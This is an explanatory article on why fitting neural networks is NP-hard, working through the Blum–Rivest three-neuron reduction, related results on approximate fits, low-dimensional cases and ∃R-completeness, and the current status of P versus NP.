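# The Computational Hardness of Constructing Neural Networks That Generalise

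## What do "constructing a generalising network" and "P ≠ NP" mean?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers so that the function gives the right output on a collection of examples, in the hope that it will also be right about examples not used in training. Even when some setting of the numbers would do this well, a computer may be unable to find one in a reasonable time. The study of this problem belongs partly to learning theory and partly to computational complexity, which classifies problems by how much computation they take.

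*Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for sources of labelled data that meet mild conditions, a network can fit almost any sample with a fixed number of parameters (its adjustable numbers). That number depends on the source, not on the size of the sample. Every network that fits a large enough sample with no more than that many parameters also predicts new data well. Yet no polynomial-time algorithm can produce these networks unless P = NP. The paper also gives a polynomial-time construction that predicts well, but it needs a bigger network and has its own sample size requirement.

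### Networks, samples and generalisation

A feedforward network takes n numbers as input and passes them through successive layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. A *threshold unit* outputs 1 if the total is at least zero and 0 otherwise. A *ReLU unit* (rectified linear unit) outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The layers before the final one are hidden, and k is the number of hidden neurons. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and the way its neurons are connected is its architecture.

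Suppose n = 2 and the N = 4 examples are the corners of a square, with (0,1) and (1,0) positive and (0,0) and (1,1) negative. A single threshold unit cannot label all four correctly. If one with weights w₁, w₂ and bias b did, the positive corners would require w₂ + b ≥ 0 and w₁ + b ≥ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0. The negative corners would require b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, a contradiction.

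Two hidden threshold units and an output unit can compute XOR. The first hidden unit outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5, the second outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5, and the output unit outputs 1 when both hidden units do. The positive region is then a diagonal strip that contains (0,1) and (1,0) but excludes (0,0) and (1,1). Each of the three neurons has two weights and a bias, so the network has nine parameters. Two hidden ReLU units give the same strip, because 0.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) is positive inside it and negative outside.

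A network that labels every training example correctly *memorises* the data. To *generalise* is different and is defined only relative to a source of data, usually modelled as a probability distribution D over labelled points. The training set consists of N independent draws from D, and a network's accuracy is the probability that it labels a new draw correctly. A method generalises if, with high probability over the training draws, the network it produces has high accuracy.

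Memorising does not guarantee this, as the square shows. Suppose that D spreads points evenly over the whole square, that the true label is positive exactly when x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and that the four training points landed on the corners, which is unlikely but simplifies the arithmetic. The network above is then right everywhere. Now consider a second network with the same architecture and the same number of parameters. One hidden unit outputs 1 when x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.5, the other outputs 1 when x₁ − x₂ ≥ −0.5, and the output unit outputs 1 unless both hidden units do. This network also labels all four corners correctly, but its accuracy on new points is 50%. Yu and colleagues point out that there is a distribution on which no network exceeds 50% accuracy. Labels set by coin flips are enough to produce one.

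More data would expose the bad strip. Each new example contradicts it with probability one half, so ten more would all agree with it only about once in a thousand times. The number of examples a method needs for a given accuracy is its *sample complexity*. The classical way to bound it uses the *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For a single threshold unit in the plane it is 3, because a straight line can split some sets of three points in all eight ways but cannot split any set of four in all sixteen. For a unit with n inputs it is n + 1.

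If a class has VC dimension d, then once the sample size N exceeds d/ε by a modest factor, with high probability *every* member of the class that fits the whole sample has an error rate below ε. For ReLU networks, as Yu and colleagues recall, the VC dimension is at most about the number of parameters times the number of layers. So a small network that fits a great deal of data will almost certainly generalise. One way to predict well is to search for such a network, but the search is the difficult part.

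### Polynomial time, NP and reductions

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it never takes more steps than some fixed power of the size of its input. For training data, the size is the number of bits needed to write it down, which grows with n, with N and with the precision of each coordinate. Classifying algorithms this way is crude, but the differences can be large. At size 100, a method that takes size³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2^size steps needs about 10³⁰.

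P is the class of yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *AI's assault on the impossible*, use Sudoku to convey the difference: filling in the grid can be painstaking, and checking a completed one takes seconds. P versus NP is the question whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions also has a quick method of solution. (NP stands for nondeterministic polynomial time, not for "not polynomial".)

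The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT. The input is a logical formula, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to its variables makes the whole formula true. In the version known as 3-SAT, the formula is a string of clauses joined by "and", each of which joins three variables or their negations by "or":

(a or b or not c) and (not a or b or c) and (not a or not b or not c)

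Setting a and c to true and b to false satisfies the formula, which is easy to check. Three variables have only eight possible assignments, but a hundred have about 10³⁰. Every known algorithm takes more than polynomial time on some formulas, including a new one from October 2026 that is faster than the exponential lower bound conjectured in the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

A *reduction* is a polynomial-time translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. For example, 3-SAT reduces to the problem of finding a clique, a group of people who are all friends with one another. Lance Fortnow's example, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends. To turn the formula above into a clique problem, make one person for each of its nine entries, and let two people be friends if their entries come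 from different clauses and do not contradict each other, as "a" and "not a" would. A clique of three then contains one person from each clause, with no contradictions, so making those three entries true satisfies the formula. Conversely, any satisfying assignment makes at least one entry true in each clause, and taking one true entry from each gives a clique of three. So a fast method for finding cliques would give a fast method for 3-SAT.

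To show that a new problem is hard, one translates a problem already believed to be hard into the new one, not the other way round. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it. 3-SAT is NP-hard, so a reduction from 3-SAT to another problem shows that the other problem is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would imply that P = NP.

These statements are about yes/no questions, while training produces a network. The *fitting problem* is the yes/no question of whether, for a given dataset and architecture, any weights label every example correctly. If an algorithm could always construct such weights in polynomial time whenever they exist, we could also use it to answer the fitting problem in polynomial time. We would run it on the dataset, stop it at its time limit, and test its output on the N examples. If the output labels them all correctly, the answer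 is yes. Otherwise, no such weights exist and the answer is no. So if the fitting problem is NP-hard, no such algorithm exists unless P = NP.

Real training uses randomness, for instance in its starting weights, so the argument must also cover randomised algorithms. A problem belongs to the class RP (randomised polynomial time) if some randomised polynomial-time algorithm never answers yes when the truth is no, and answers yes at least half the time when the truth is yes. Repeating such an algorithm twenty times reduces the chance of missing a true yes to less than one in a million. One of Yu and colleagues' constructions similarly draws a random vector that has an even chance of being suitable, and draws again if it is not. A randomised constructor of networks puts the fitting problem in RP, because we can test each network on the data and answer yes only if it fits. Hardness results for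 randomised learners therefore tend to carry the condition "unless RP = NP". Because P lies inside RP and RP inside NP, assuming RP ≠ NP is at least as strong as assuming P ≠ NP.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every algorithm for an NP-hard problem gives wrong answers or takes more than polynomial time on some inputs. This does not establish how common those inputs are or whether they arise in practice. The datasets a reduction produces are unusual because their points are placed to encode a formula. Fortnow remarks in the same post that even if P ≠ NP, SAT solvers and neural networks could work well on the problems people care about.

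### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

In the first task, the architecture is small and fixed, and the goal is to find weights for it. For a network with two hidden threshold units and one output unit, the diagonal strip is a solution on the four corners. A computer can also solve this task in polynomial time for any number of points in the plane. A straight line can split N points in at most about N² ways, so trying every pair of splits takes about N⁴ attempts. In n dimensions the number of splits grows roughly like Nⁿ, so this method is no longer polynomial when n is part of the input. Fitting this three-neuron network is then NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP.

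The second task leaves the architecture open and asks for the smallest network that fits. On the corners the answer is k = 2, since one threshold unit fails. The general problem is also NP-hard, but the hardness comes from requiring the smallest network. When the network may have roughly as many parameters as there are examples, known methods can build, in polynomial time, one that memorises the examples, and Yu and colleagues list several. Such a network may or may not generalise.

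The third task is to predict labels by any method, with or without a network. For example, one rule gives each new point in the square the label of its nearest corner. With the distribution used above, this rule is right 75% of the time without any training. An "improper" learner may output any rule, while a "proper" learner must output one of the same form as the target. An improper learner can avoid the fitting problem, so the NP-hardness of fitting does not carry over to prediction. No one has shown that predicting as well as a small network does is NP-hard. The evidence that it is difficult rests on other assumptions, many of them borrowed from cryptography.

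So the common claim that "training neural networks is NP-hard" is true of the first task and, for a different reason, of the second. It is unproved for the third, the task most users of neural networks have in mind.

### Where P versus NP stands

These hardness results all assume P ≠ NP, which is still a conjecture. P versus NP was open on 3 December 2026, according to both Fortnow and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI. The algebraic counterpart of P versus NP had been settled on 23 November, when Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. OpenAI released another within hours, and both proofs came with versions verified in the proof-checking language Lean.

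The counterpart concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables follow the same pattern with more terms. The determinant has fast algorithms. VP is, roughly, the class of polynomials that small circuits can compute using only addition and multiplication, and it contains the determinant. VNP is a larger class in which the permanent is among the hardest members. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that the two classes differ. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives a new bound, under which the permanent of an m × m table needs circuits of size at least 2 to the power of a constant times (log m)^(4/3). Any polynomial m^c equals 2 to the power c·log m, so the bound eventually exceeds every polynomial. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in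 my kitchen* that OpenAI's version has the exponent 5/4 instead of 4/3.

This does not settle P versus NP, because circuits that can only add and multiply may be much weaker than ordinary computers, which can also inspect individual bits and branch on their values. To show how much the two settings differ, Fortnow points out that a randomised algorithm can easily decide whether an algebraic circuit computes anything other than zero, while the corresponding question for logical circuits, whether any input makes the output true, is NP-complete (NP-hard and itself in NP).

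Experts interpret the news differently. Fortnow is confident that P ≠ NP and does not expect to live to see a proof, by human or machine. Aaronson lowered his probability that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% when AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result. Basu and Sabin report that a day or so later, Aaronson wrote that a proof felt close for the first time. If P = NP, theorems that assume P ≠ NP would no longer show that a problem is hard, but the problem might still be hard in practice, because the algorithm behind the proof could be too slow to use.

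## Why is it NP-hard to fit data with a network of three neurons?

A single threshold unit is easy to fit. The unit computes the total w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, or w·x + b for short, and each example puts one linear condition on the unknown weights and bias. The total must be at least zero on a positive example and below zero on a negative one. Linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear conditions, handles such problems in polynomial time. Megiddo (1988), in *On the Complexity of Polyhedral Separability*, adds one more unknown, r, for the gap between the two labels. The program is to maximise r subject to these conditions:

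- w·x + b ≥ r for every positive example
- w·x + b ≤ −r for every negative example
- r ≥ 0, and every weight lies between −1 and 1

For data with both labels, the solution fits if the largest possible r is above zero, and no weights fit if it is zero. To see why, suppose some weights fit and the highest total on any negative example is −s. Adding s/2 to the bias puts every positive total at s/2 or more and every negative total at −s/2 or less. Shrinking all the numbers by a common factor then brings the weights into range and keeps r positive.

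When the examples are the corners of the square and only (0,0) is negative, the program returns w₁ = w₂ = 1, b = −1/2 and r = 1/2. No single threshold unit can fit the XOR labels, so with those labels the largest possible r is zero.

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron rule is an older method for the same task. When it misclassifies an example, it adds the example to the weights if the example is positive and subtracts it if negative. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) reproduces the proof that on separable data the rule makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, where R is the length of the longest example and γ is the distance from a separating boundary to the nearest example. This bound is not polynomial, because γ can shrink exponentially as n grows, so linear programming gives a safer guarantee.

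This method fails when there are two hidden threshold units between the inputs and the output unit, because the examples don't include the hidden units' correct outputs. If we knew those outputs for every example, we could find the weights with three linear programs, one for each neuron. But there are 4^N ways to fill in two hidden outputs on N examples. In 1988 Blum and Rivest proved in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* that deciding whether any of them lets the network fit the data is NP-complete, even when every input is 0 or 1.

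### Judd's loading problem and Megiddo's hyperplanes

Two earlier results led to this theorem. Judd (1988), in *Neural Network Design and the Complexity of Learning*, compared training to filling in the blanks in a sentence, where the architecture fixes the position of every word and the learner must find the missing ones. Judd's article *On the complexity of loading shallow neural networks* (1988) calls this "loading" data into a network. Judd proved that loading is NP-complete when the architecture is part of the input. Blum and Rivest report that it stays NP-complete even if the network only has to get two-thirds of the examples right.

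The networks in Judd's proof have irregular wiring and a number of hidden units that grows with the number of inputs, so the difficulty might have come from these odd architectures. Judd did find that some shallow networks are easy to load. Loading takes polynomial time when the graph of how a network's parts interact is close enough to a tree, but it is NP-complete even when the graph is a two-dimensional grid.

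Megiddo proved that a problem in geometry is NP-complete. A *hyperplane* is the n-dimensional counterpart of a line in the plane, and a *half-space* is everything on one side of it. The problem is to decide, given two sets of points P and Q, whether there are two half-spaces whose overlap contains all of P and none of Q. The proof translates logical formulas into points.

Because P includes the origin, we can write the half-spaces as w·x < 1 and v·x < 1. For each variable j, Megiddo puts the points at 1/7 and −1/7 on axis j into P, and those at 1/6 and −1/6 into Q. The points in P force w_j and v_j to lie between −7 and 7. The points in Q force one of the two numbers above 6 and the other below −6. If we read a positive w_j as "variable j is true", then w encodes an assignment and v encodes the opposite one.

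Each clause has six entries and adds one point to P, placed so that a signed sum of six weights must exceed −30. If all six entries are false, the sum is below −36. If at least one is true, the sum is above 6 − 35 = −29. Since v must meet the same conditions, the formula must stay true when every variable flips. Megiddo ensures this by replacing each variable x with the statement "exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is true", whose truth value does not change when both flip.

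The proof needs points at two different distances along the same axis. If every input is 0 or 1, each axis has only one point besides the origin, so the proof fails, and Blum and Rivest needed another proof.

### From set splitting to labelled points

Their reduction starts from *set splitting*, which László Lovász had proved NP-complete. (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar mistakenly name three-dimensional matching.) Given n elements and a collection of sets of these elements, the problem is to decide whether we can divide the elements into two groups so that no set falls entirely inside one group. The sets {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3} have no such split, because two of the three elements must share a group.

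Blum and Rivest turn the elements and sets into examples with n inputs, one input for each element:

- The origin, with 0 in every position, is positive.
- For each element i, the point with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere is negative.
- For each set, the point with 1 in the positions of its elements and 0 elsewhere is positive.

They then prove that a split exists exactly when some two half-spaces have an overlap that contains every positive example and no negative one. A network computes such an overlap when each hidden unit outputs 1 on one of the half-spaces and the output unit computes AND.

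**From a split to half-spaces.** Suppose that groups A and B split the sets. Let H₁ be the half-space a·x > −1/2, where a_i = −1 if element i is in A and a_i = n if it is in B. H₁ contains the origin, because 0 > −1/2, and excludes the negative point of each element of A, because −1 < −1/2. It also contains each set's positive point. The set has at least one element in B, which contributes n to a·x, and its other elements, at most n − 1 of them, contribute at least −1 each, so the sum is at least 1. Define H₂ in the same way with A and B swapped. H₂ contains every positive point and excludes the negative points of the elements of B. Every element is in A or B, so the overlap of H₁ and H₂ contains every positive point and excludes every negative point.

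**From half-spaces to a split.** Suppose that the overlap of two half-spaces contains every positive point and no negative point, and that the first half-space is the set of points where a·x + c ≥ 0. It contains the origin, so c ≥ 0. Put element i in group A if this half-space excludes its negative point, which means a_i + c < 0 and hence a_i < 0. Put all other elements in group B. The second half-space must exclude their negative points. Now suppose that some set lay entirely inside A. At that set's positive point, a·x + c would equal a_i + c for one element i, which is negative, plus the weights of the set's other elements, which are also negative. The first half-space would then exclude a positive point, a contradiction. The same argument applied to the second half-space shows that no set lies entirely inside B.

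Blum and Rivest's example has elements 1, 2 and 3 and the sets {1,2} and {2,3}. The groups {1,3} and {2} split both sets. With n = 3, H₁ is −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ > −1/2 and H₂ is 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ > −1/2.

| Example | Label | −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ | 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ | In the overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | positive | 0 | 0 | yes |
| (1,0,0) | negative | −1 | 3 | no, outside H₁ |
| (0,1,0) | negative | 3 | −1 | no, outside H₂ |
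| (0,0,1) | negative | −1 | 3 | no, outside H₁ |
| (1,1,0) | positive | 2 | 2 | yes |
| (0,1,1) | positive | 2 | 2 | yes |

If we add the set {1,3}, the point (1,0,1) becomes a positive example and no pair of half-spaces fits the examples. The two half-spaces must together exclude all three negative points, so one of them must exclude at least two. That half-space then also excludes the sum of those two points, which is a positive example.

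### Forcing the output unit to compute AND

So far the output unit computes AND, but a fitting algorithm may also choose that unit's weights. A threshold unit can compute 14 of the 16 functions of two bits, all but XOR and its opposite. Two of the 14 are constant and cannot fit data with both labels. Four depend on only one hidden unit, so a single half-space would have to separate the labels. Another four output 1 on exactly one combination of hidden outputs, and reversing hidden units as needed turns these into AND. The last four output 0 on exactly one combination, so the negative examples would have to lie inside the overlap of two half-spaces and the positive examples outside it.

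The last case would break the reduction. If every set has at least two elements, the region where x₁ + … + xₙ lies between 1/2 and 3/2 contains all the negative points and no positive ones, so a network with this output unit could fit the data whether or not a split exists.

Blum and Rivest close the loophole by adding three inputs, which are 0 in all the earlier examples, and six new examples, which are 0 in the first n positions. In the three new positions, (1,0,1) and (0,1,1) are positive, and (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1) and (1,1,1) are negative. The origin, which is (0,0,0) in these positions, is already a positive example.

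They state without proof that these points leave AND as the only option. The proof is short. For any neuron, the totals at two points add up to w·(p + q) + 2b, which depends only on the sum p + q of the points. Every pair of positive points here has the same sum as some pair of negative points:

- (1,0,1) + (0,1,1) = (1,1,1) + (0,0,1)
- (0,0,0) + (1,0,1) = (1,0,0) + (0,0,1)
- (0,0,0) + (0,1,1) = (0,1,0) + (0,0,1)

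If a single half-space contained the positive points and no negative ones, the total on the left of the first line would be at least zero and the total on the right would be below zero, which is impossible. If the overlap of two half-spaces contained all the negative points and no positive ones, each of the three positive points would lie outside at least one of the half-spaces. One half-space would then exclude at least two positive points and contain all the negative ones, which contradicts one of the three equations.

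The extra examples do no harm when a split exists. Add x_{n+1} + x_{n+2} − x_{n+3} to the left side of H₁ and subtract the same expression from the left side of H₂. Both new positive points then score 0 in both half-spaces. H₁ excludes (0,0,1), and H₂ excludes the other three negative points. In the worked example, this network fits all 12 examples on 6 inputs:

- The first hidden unit outputs 1 when −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ + x₄ + x₅ − x₆ ≥ −1/2.
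- The second hidden unit outputs 1 when 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − x₄ − x₅ + x₆ ≥ −1/2.
- The output unit outputs 1 when both hidden units do.

So a polynomial-time algorithm for fitting this network would also solve set splitting. Blum and Rivest add that the problem stays NP-complete if the two hidden units must share their weights and differ only in their thresholds, or if all weights must be +1 or −1. Lin and Vitter show in *Complexity Results on Learning by Neural Nets* that fitting is NP-complete even for a network of two neurons, where the output unit receives the raw inputs as well as the output of the single hidden unit.

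### Why the weights must have short descriptions

NP-completeness also requires that the problem belong to NP. A set of weights that fits the data is a natural certificate, since we can check it by running the network once on each example. But weights are real numbers, and a certificate must be short enough to write in polynomially many bits. We therefore need to show that if any weights fit, some weights that short fit too.

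If a network fits the N examples, we can replace the weights of a hidden unit with any others that give the same outputs on those examples. After a small shift of the bias and a rescaling, these weights are the solutions of a system of linear inequalities: w·x + b ≥ 1 on the examples where the unit outputs 1, and w·x + b ≤ −1 on the rest. If the system has a solution, it has one that we can find by turning at most n + 1 of the inequalities into equations and setting any remaining unknowns to zero. By Cramer's rule, each unknown in that solution is a ratio of two determinants whose entries are 0, 1 or −1. A determinant with m rows of such entries is at most m! in absolute value, so each weight needs on the order of n log n bits. For n = 100, that is about 530 bits each for the numerator and denominator. The output unit has only two inputs and can use small weights.

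The argument depends on threshold units and a perfect fit. In *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete*, Abrahamsen et al. study general networks, where the task is to decide whether any weights keep the total error below a given limit. They show that this is equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Most researchers expect that problem to lie outside NP. If it does, there may be no certificate that lets an algorithm quickly check that good weights exist.

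### Continuous units and few inputs

Threshold units jump from 0 to 1, but most networks in use by the late 1980s had smooth units. Blum and Rivest left open whether fitting is also hard with sigmoid units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve, though they expected it to be. DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag (1995), in *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions*, explain that the answer depends on the curve. Sontag had built smooth, bounded functions with which two hidden units can fit any dataset, so the answer to the fitting problem is always yes. These functions are very artificial, but because they exist, a hardness proof must use properties of the function beyond smoothness and boundedness.

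DasGupta and colleagues proved NP-completeness for a network with a threshold output unit and two hidden units that output 0 when their total is below 0, the total itself between 0 and 1, and 1 above that. They again reduce from set splitting, but with sets of exactly three elements. The proof is harder because the hidden outputs can lie between 0 and 1, which lets the output unit cut off a corner that it could not cut with threshold hidden units. The positive examples may then lie in the overlap of three half-spaces, a·x > −1/2, b·x > −1/2 and (a + b)·x > c, where c is negative. Such a solution sorts the elements into three groups rather than two, according to which half-space excludes their negative points.

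To recover a split, the proof must move the elements of the third group, whose points only the third half-space excludes, into the other two. DasGupta and colleagues do this by solving an easy satisfiability problem, but the signs of the weights are enough: element i of the third group goes to the first group if a_i ≤ 0 and to the second if a_i > 0. Suppose a set has one element in the first group and two in the third. The first element's weight is at most −1/2, and the set's positive point requires the three weights to sum to more than −1/2. So at least one of the other two weights is positive, and that element moves to the second group, which splits the set. If a set instead has one element in the second group and two in the third, the same reasoning shows that one of the two has b_i > 0. Since a_i + b_i is negative for every element of the third group, that element has a_i < 0 and moves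 to the first group. The remaining kinds of set follow in the same way.

The result holds even when every weight must be −2, −1 or 1, so the hardness does not come from needing very precise weights. DasGupta and colleagues could not settle the case of the standard sigmoid but conjectured that it is also hard. Later work covers ReLU units.

All these reductions use one input for each element, so the number of inputs, n, grows with the problem. When n is constant, fitting k hidden threshold units takes polynomial time. Megiddo showed that if hyperplanes can separate the examples, we can choose each hyperplane from a finite list. At most n + 1 of the examples, together with a choice of which weights equal 1 or −1, determine each candidate on the list. An algorithm can then try every combination of k candidates. DasGupta and colleagues add a final test of whether an output unit can turn the hidden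 outputs into the right labels, and note that the method extends to their continuous units.

However, the exponent grows with n and k. One hyperplane can split N points in about Nⁿ ways, so two hidden units and 1,000 examples give about 10¹² combinations for two inputs and 10¹²⁰ for twenty. In *The parameterized complexity of some geometric problems in unbounded dimension*, Giannopoulos, Knauer and Rote proved that separation by two hyperplanes is W[1]-hard. This means that no algorithm can keep the dimension out of the exponent of N unless two classes of parameterised complexity, FPT and W[1], are equal.

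### Larger networks, typical data and prediction

The Blum–Rivest theorem applies to networks with two hidden units, and its reduction fails if a third is added. Suppose that every set has at least two elements, and let t be the sum of all n + 3 inputs. Let the first hidden unit output 1 when t ≤ 1/2, the second when t ≥ 3/2, and the third when the last three inputs add up to at most 5/2. The output unit outputs 1 when at least two hidden units do. This network fits every dataset that the reduction produces, whether or not a split exists, and no search is needed to find its weights.

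That does not make larger networks easy to fit in general. Blum and Rivest proved NP-completeness for any number of hidden units up to a polynomial in n, provided that the output unit must compute AND, which rules out the trick just described. *Loading Deep Networks Is Hard* notes that the general loading problem remains intractable under many strong restrictions on the architecture or the data. But these results all assume an architecture fixed in advance, and DasGupta and colleagues point out that training methods that add units as they go do not face the same barrier.

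Adding inputs can also make fitting easier. Blum and Rivest considered a network whose output unit computes XOR and proved that fitting it is NP-complete if inputs can take three values. Yet a single threshold unit can fit any data that this network can if it also receives the products of all pairs of inputs. This is because the two hidden units disagree exactly when the product of their totals is negative, and that product is quadratic in the inputs. For example, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ ≥ 1/2 computes XOR on the corners of the square. The number of inputs rises from n to about n², and fitting becomes a linear program.

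Blum and Rivest presented their theorem as support for the view that training is intrinsically difficult, at a time when backpropagation, the standard training method, ran very slowly. The theorem is consistent with that slowness but does not explain it, because nobody had shown that the slow cases resembled the datasets used in the reduction. Those datasets consist of the origin, points with a single 1, points whose 1s mark the members of a set, and six extra points that constrain the output unit. The theorem therefore gives no estimate of how often images, speech or text are hard to fit. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, also warns against reading it as a proof that small networks are impossible to train in practice.

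The theorem also does not address new data, since the fitting problem contains no distribution. DasGupta and colleagues showed that, unless RP = NP, the hardness carries over to prediction for a learner that must output a network of the given form. A learner that may output any rule could fit the reduction's examples with the network of three hidden units.

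## Which easier versions of the fitting problem are still NP-hard?

The three-neuron theorem applies to threshold units that must perfectly fit data with any number of inputs. In practice, an approximate fit is usually enough, the data may have few inputs, and the computer rounds the weights. A few of these changes make fitting easy, but most leave it NP-hard, and some versions with ReLU or polynomial units seem to be harder than any problem in NP.

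### Approximate fits

Linear programming finds a single threshold unit that fits the data perfectly, if one exists. This method can fail when even a few labels are wrong, because it doesn't identify which examples to ignore. Guruswami and Raghavendra proved in 2006 that even when some threshold unit labels 99% of the examples correctly, finding one that labels 51% correctly is NP-hard. The theorem also holds with any percentage below 100 in place of 99 and any above 50 in place of 51. A unit that always outputs the more common label gets at least half the examples right.

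A linear program can also test whether a single ReLU unit can match numeric targets exactly on every example. Where the target y is positive, the total w·x + b must equal y, and where y is zero, the total must be zero or less. These conditions are linear in w and b.

The difficulty starts when no perfect fit exists and the goal is to minimise the sum of squared errors. A small case has one input, no bias and two examples, with targets of 1 at x = 1 and 2 at x = −1. A positive weight can reduce the error only on the first example, and the best one, w = 1, leaves a total error of 4. A negative weight can reduce the error only on the second, and the best one, w = −2, leaves a total error of 1. A method that starts from a positive weight and improves it in small steps will stop at w = 1 and miss the better solution at w = −2.

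With n inputs and such a pair of examples on each axis, there are 2ⁿ of these local optima. That dataset is still easy to fit, because we can choose each weight separately. In general the weights interact, and Goel, Klivans, Manurangsi and Reichman (2021) proved that finding the best-fitting single ReLU is NP-hard when n is part of the input. For a weighted sum of k ≥ 2 ReLUs, they proved NP-hardness even when some such network fits the data perfectly.

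Even if a perfect fit is hard to find, a network that misses only one of the N examples may still be easy to find, and its error rate goes to zero as the dataset grows. For several classes of network, Vu (1997) proved the stronger result that it is NP-hard to bring the root-mean-square error within a certain distance of the best possible, where that distance does not shrink as N grows.

Bounding the weights makes the problem easier. A unit with small weights changes its output only gradually from point to point, whereas some of the weights in the three-neuron reduction are as large as n. Goel and colleagues gave algorithms for networks with bounded weights whose running time depends mainly on ε, the amount by which their error may exceed the best possible. For a single ReLU the time is roughly exponential in 1/ε², and under a hardness assumption no algorithm that outputs a ReLU can do much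 better. This is feasible in theory for a fixed ε, but 1/ε² is 100 when ε is 0.1 and 10,000 when ε is 0.01.

### Few inputs

The three-neuron reduction does not apply when n is small. Arora, Basu, Mianjy and Mukherjee (2018) gave an algorithm that finds the best weights for a network with one hidden layer of k ReLUs and one output.

The algorithm relies on a simplification. A hidden unit with outgoing weight c contributes c·ReLU(w·x + b) to the output. If c is positive, we can multiply w and b by c and replace the outgoing weight with 1. If c is negative, we can do the same with −c and replace the outgoing weight with −1. The search then goes as follows:

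1. Choose a sign for each hidden unit, which gives 2^k possibilities.
2. For each hidden unit, choose the examples on which it is active, meaning that its total is positive. A hyperplane must separate these examples from the others, so there are about Nⁿ choices for one unit and N^(nk) for all of them.
3. Find the best weights for these choices. The output on each example is now a linear function of the weights, so minimising the squared error is a convex problem that takes polynomial time.
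4. Keep the best result over all the choices.

The running time is 2^k · N^(nk) times a polynomial in N, n and k. With n and k fixed, this is polynomial in N, with exponent nk plus a constant. But two inputs, five hidden units and 1,000 examples already give about 3 × 10³¹ cases.

Froese and Hertrich (2023) proved that fitting is NP-hard even for n = 2 if k may grow with the data, for both ReLU and threshold units. So no algorithm can remove k from the exponent, even when n is small, unless P = NP. Megiddo had proved a closely related result in 1988, that deciding whether k lines can separate two sets of points in the plane is NP-complete.

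The problem also stays hard when k is fixed and n grows. Finding the best single ReLU is then NP-hard, as above, and also W[1]-hard with n as the parameter. So the exponent of N in the running time must depend on n unless FPT = W[1], as with separation by two hyperplanes. Froese and Hertrich proved the same W[1]-hardness for fitting data perfectly with four ReLUs.

When n and k are both fixed, the algorithm of Arora and colleagues handles networks with one hidden layer and one output. Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2023), in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, extend it to every network of constant size in which each hidden neuron feeds at most one other neuron, including those with several hidden layers and outputs. The simplification above relies on this condition. If a hidden neuron feeds two others through weights c₁ and c₂, we can move only one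 of these into the incoming weights. The other still multiplies unknown weights, so the problem in step 3 is no longer convex.

Brand and colleagues describe the remaining constant-size networks as an open question, but they show how to convert any such architecture into another of the same depth that can compute every function the original can and can be trained in polynomial time. The conversion can be pictured as giving each hidden neuron a separate copy for every neuron it feeds. The new network's size depends only on the size of the old one. However, its best weights may give a function that the original network cannot compute, so this does not solve the original fitting problem.

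### Exact real weights

Unlike a threshold network, a network whose units output real numbers may need weights with no short description. Its fitting problem belongs to ∃R (the existential theory of the reals), a class that contains NP. A problem is in ∃R if it reduces to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. For example, the only solutions to the system x·y = 1, x = y + y have y = 1/√2 or y = −1/√2, neither of which can be written exactly with finitely many digits.

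Abrahamsen and colleagues proved that fitting is *∃R-complete*, meaning that it is in ∃R and every problem in ∃R reduces to it. To show that it is in ∃R, they use the weights as the certificate, which an idealised computer checks with exact real arithmetic. To show that every problem in ∃R reduces to it, they need datasets that force weights to satisfy equations.

They start from a form of the problem in which every equation is x + y = z or x·y = 1. A network can express the second kind because weights in successive layers multiply. Take three inputs s₁, s₂ and s₃, two hidden neurons that pass on their totals unchanged, and one output. Fix two of the weights so that the output is

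x·s₁ + z·(y·s₂ − s₃)

with x, y and z still to be found. An example with input (0,1,0) and target 1 forces z·y = 1. An example with input (1,0,1) and target 0 forces x = z. Any weights that fit both examples therefore satisfy x·y = 1. Other examples force two weights to add up to zero, and combining these pieces gives a dataset that some network fits exactly when the whole system has a solution. A last step removes the need to fix weights in advance.

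The theorem holds for networks with one hidden layer, three outputs, inputs and targets that are all 0 or 1, and an error limit of zero. The neurons can be linear, but the architecture must leave out some connections. Brand and colleagues point out that if a linear network has every connection between successive layers, fitting it by squared error is a standard regression problem with an efficient solution.

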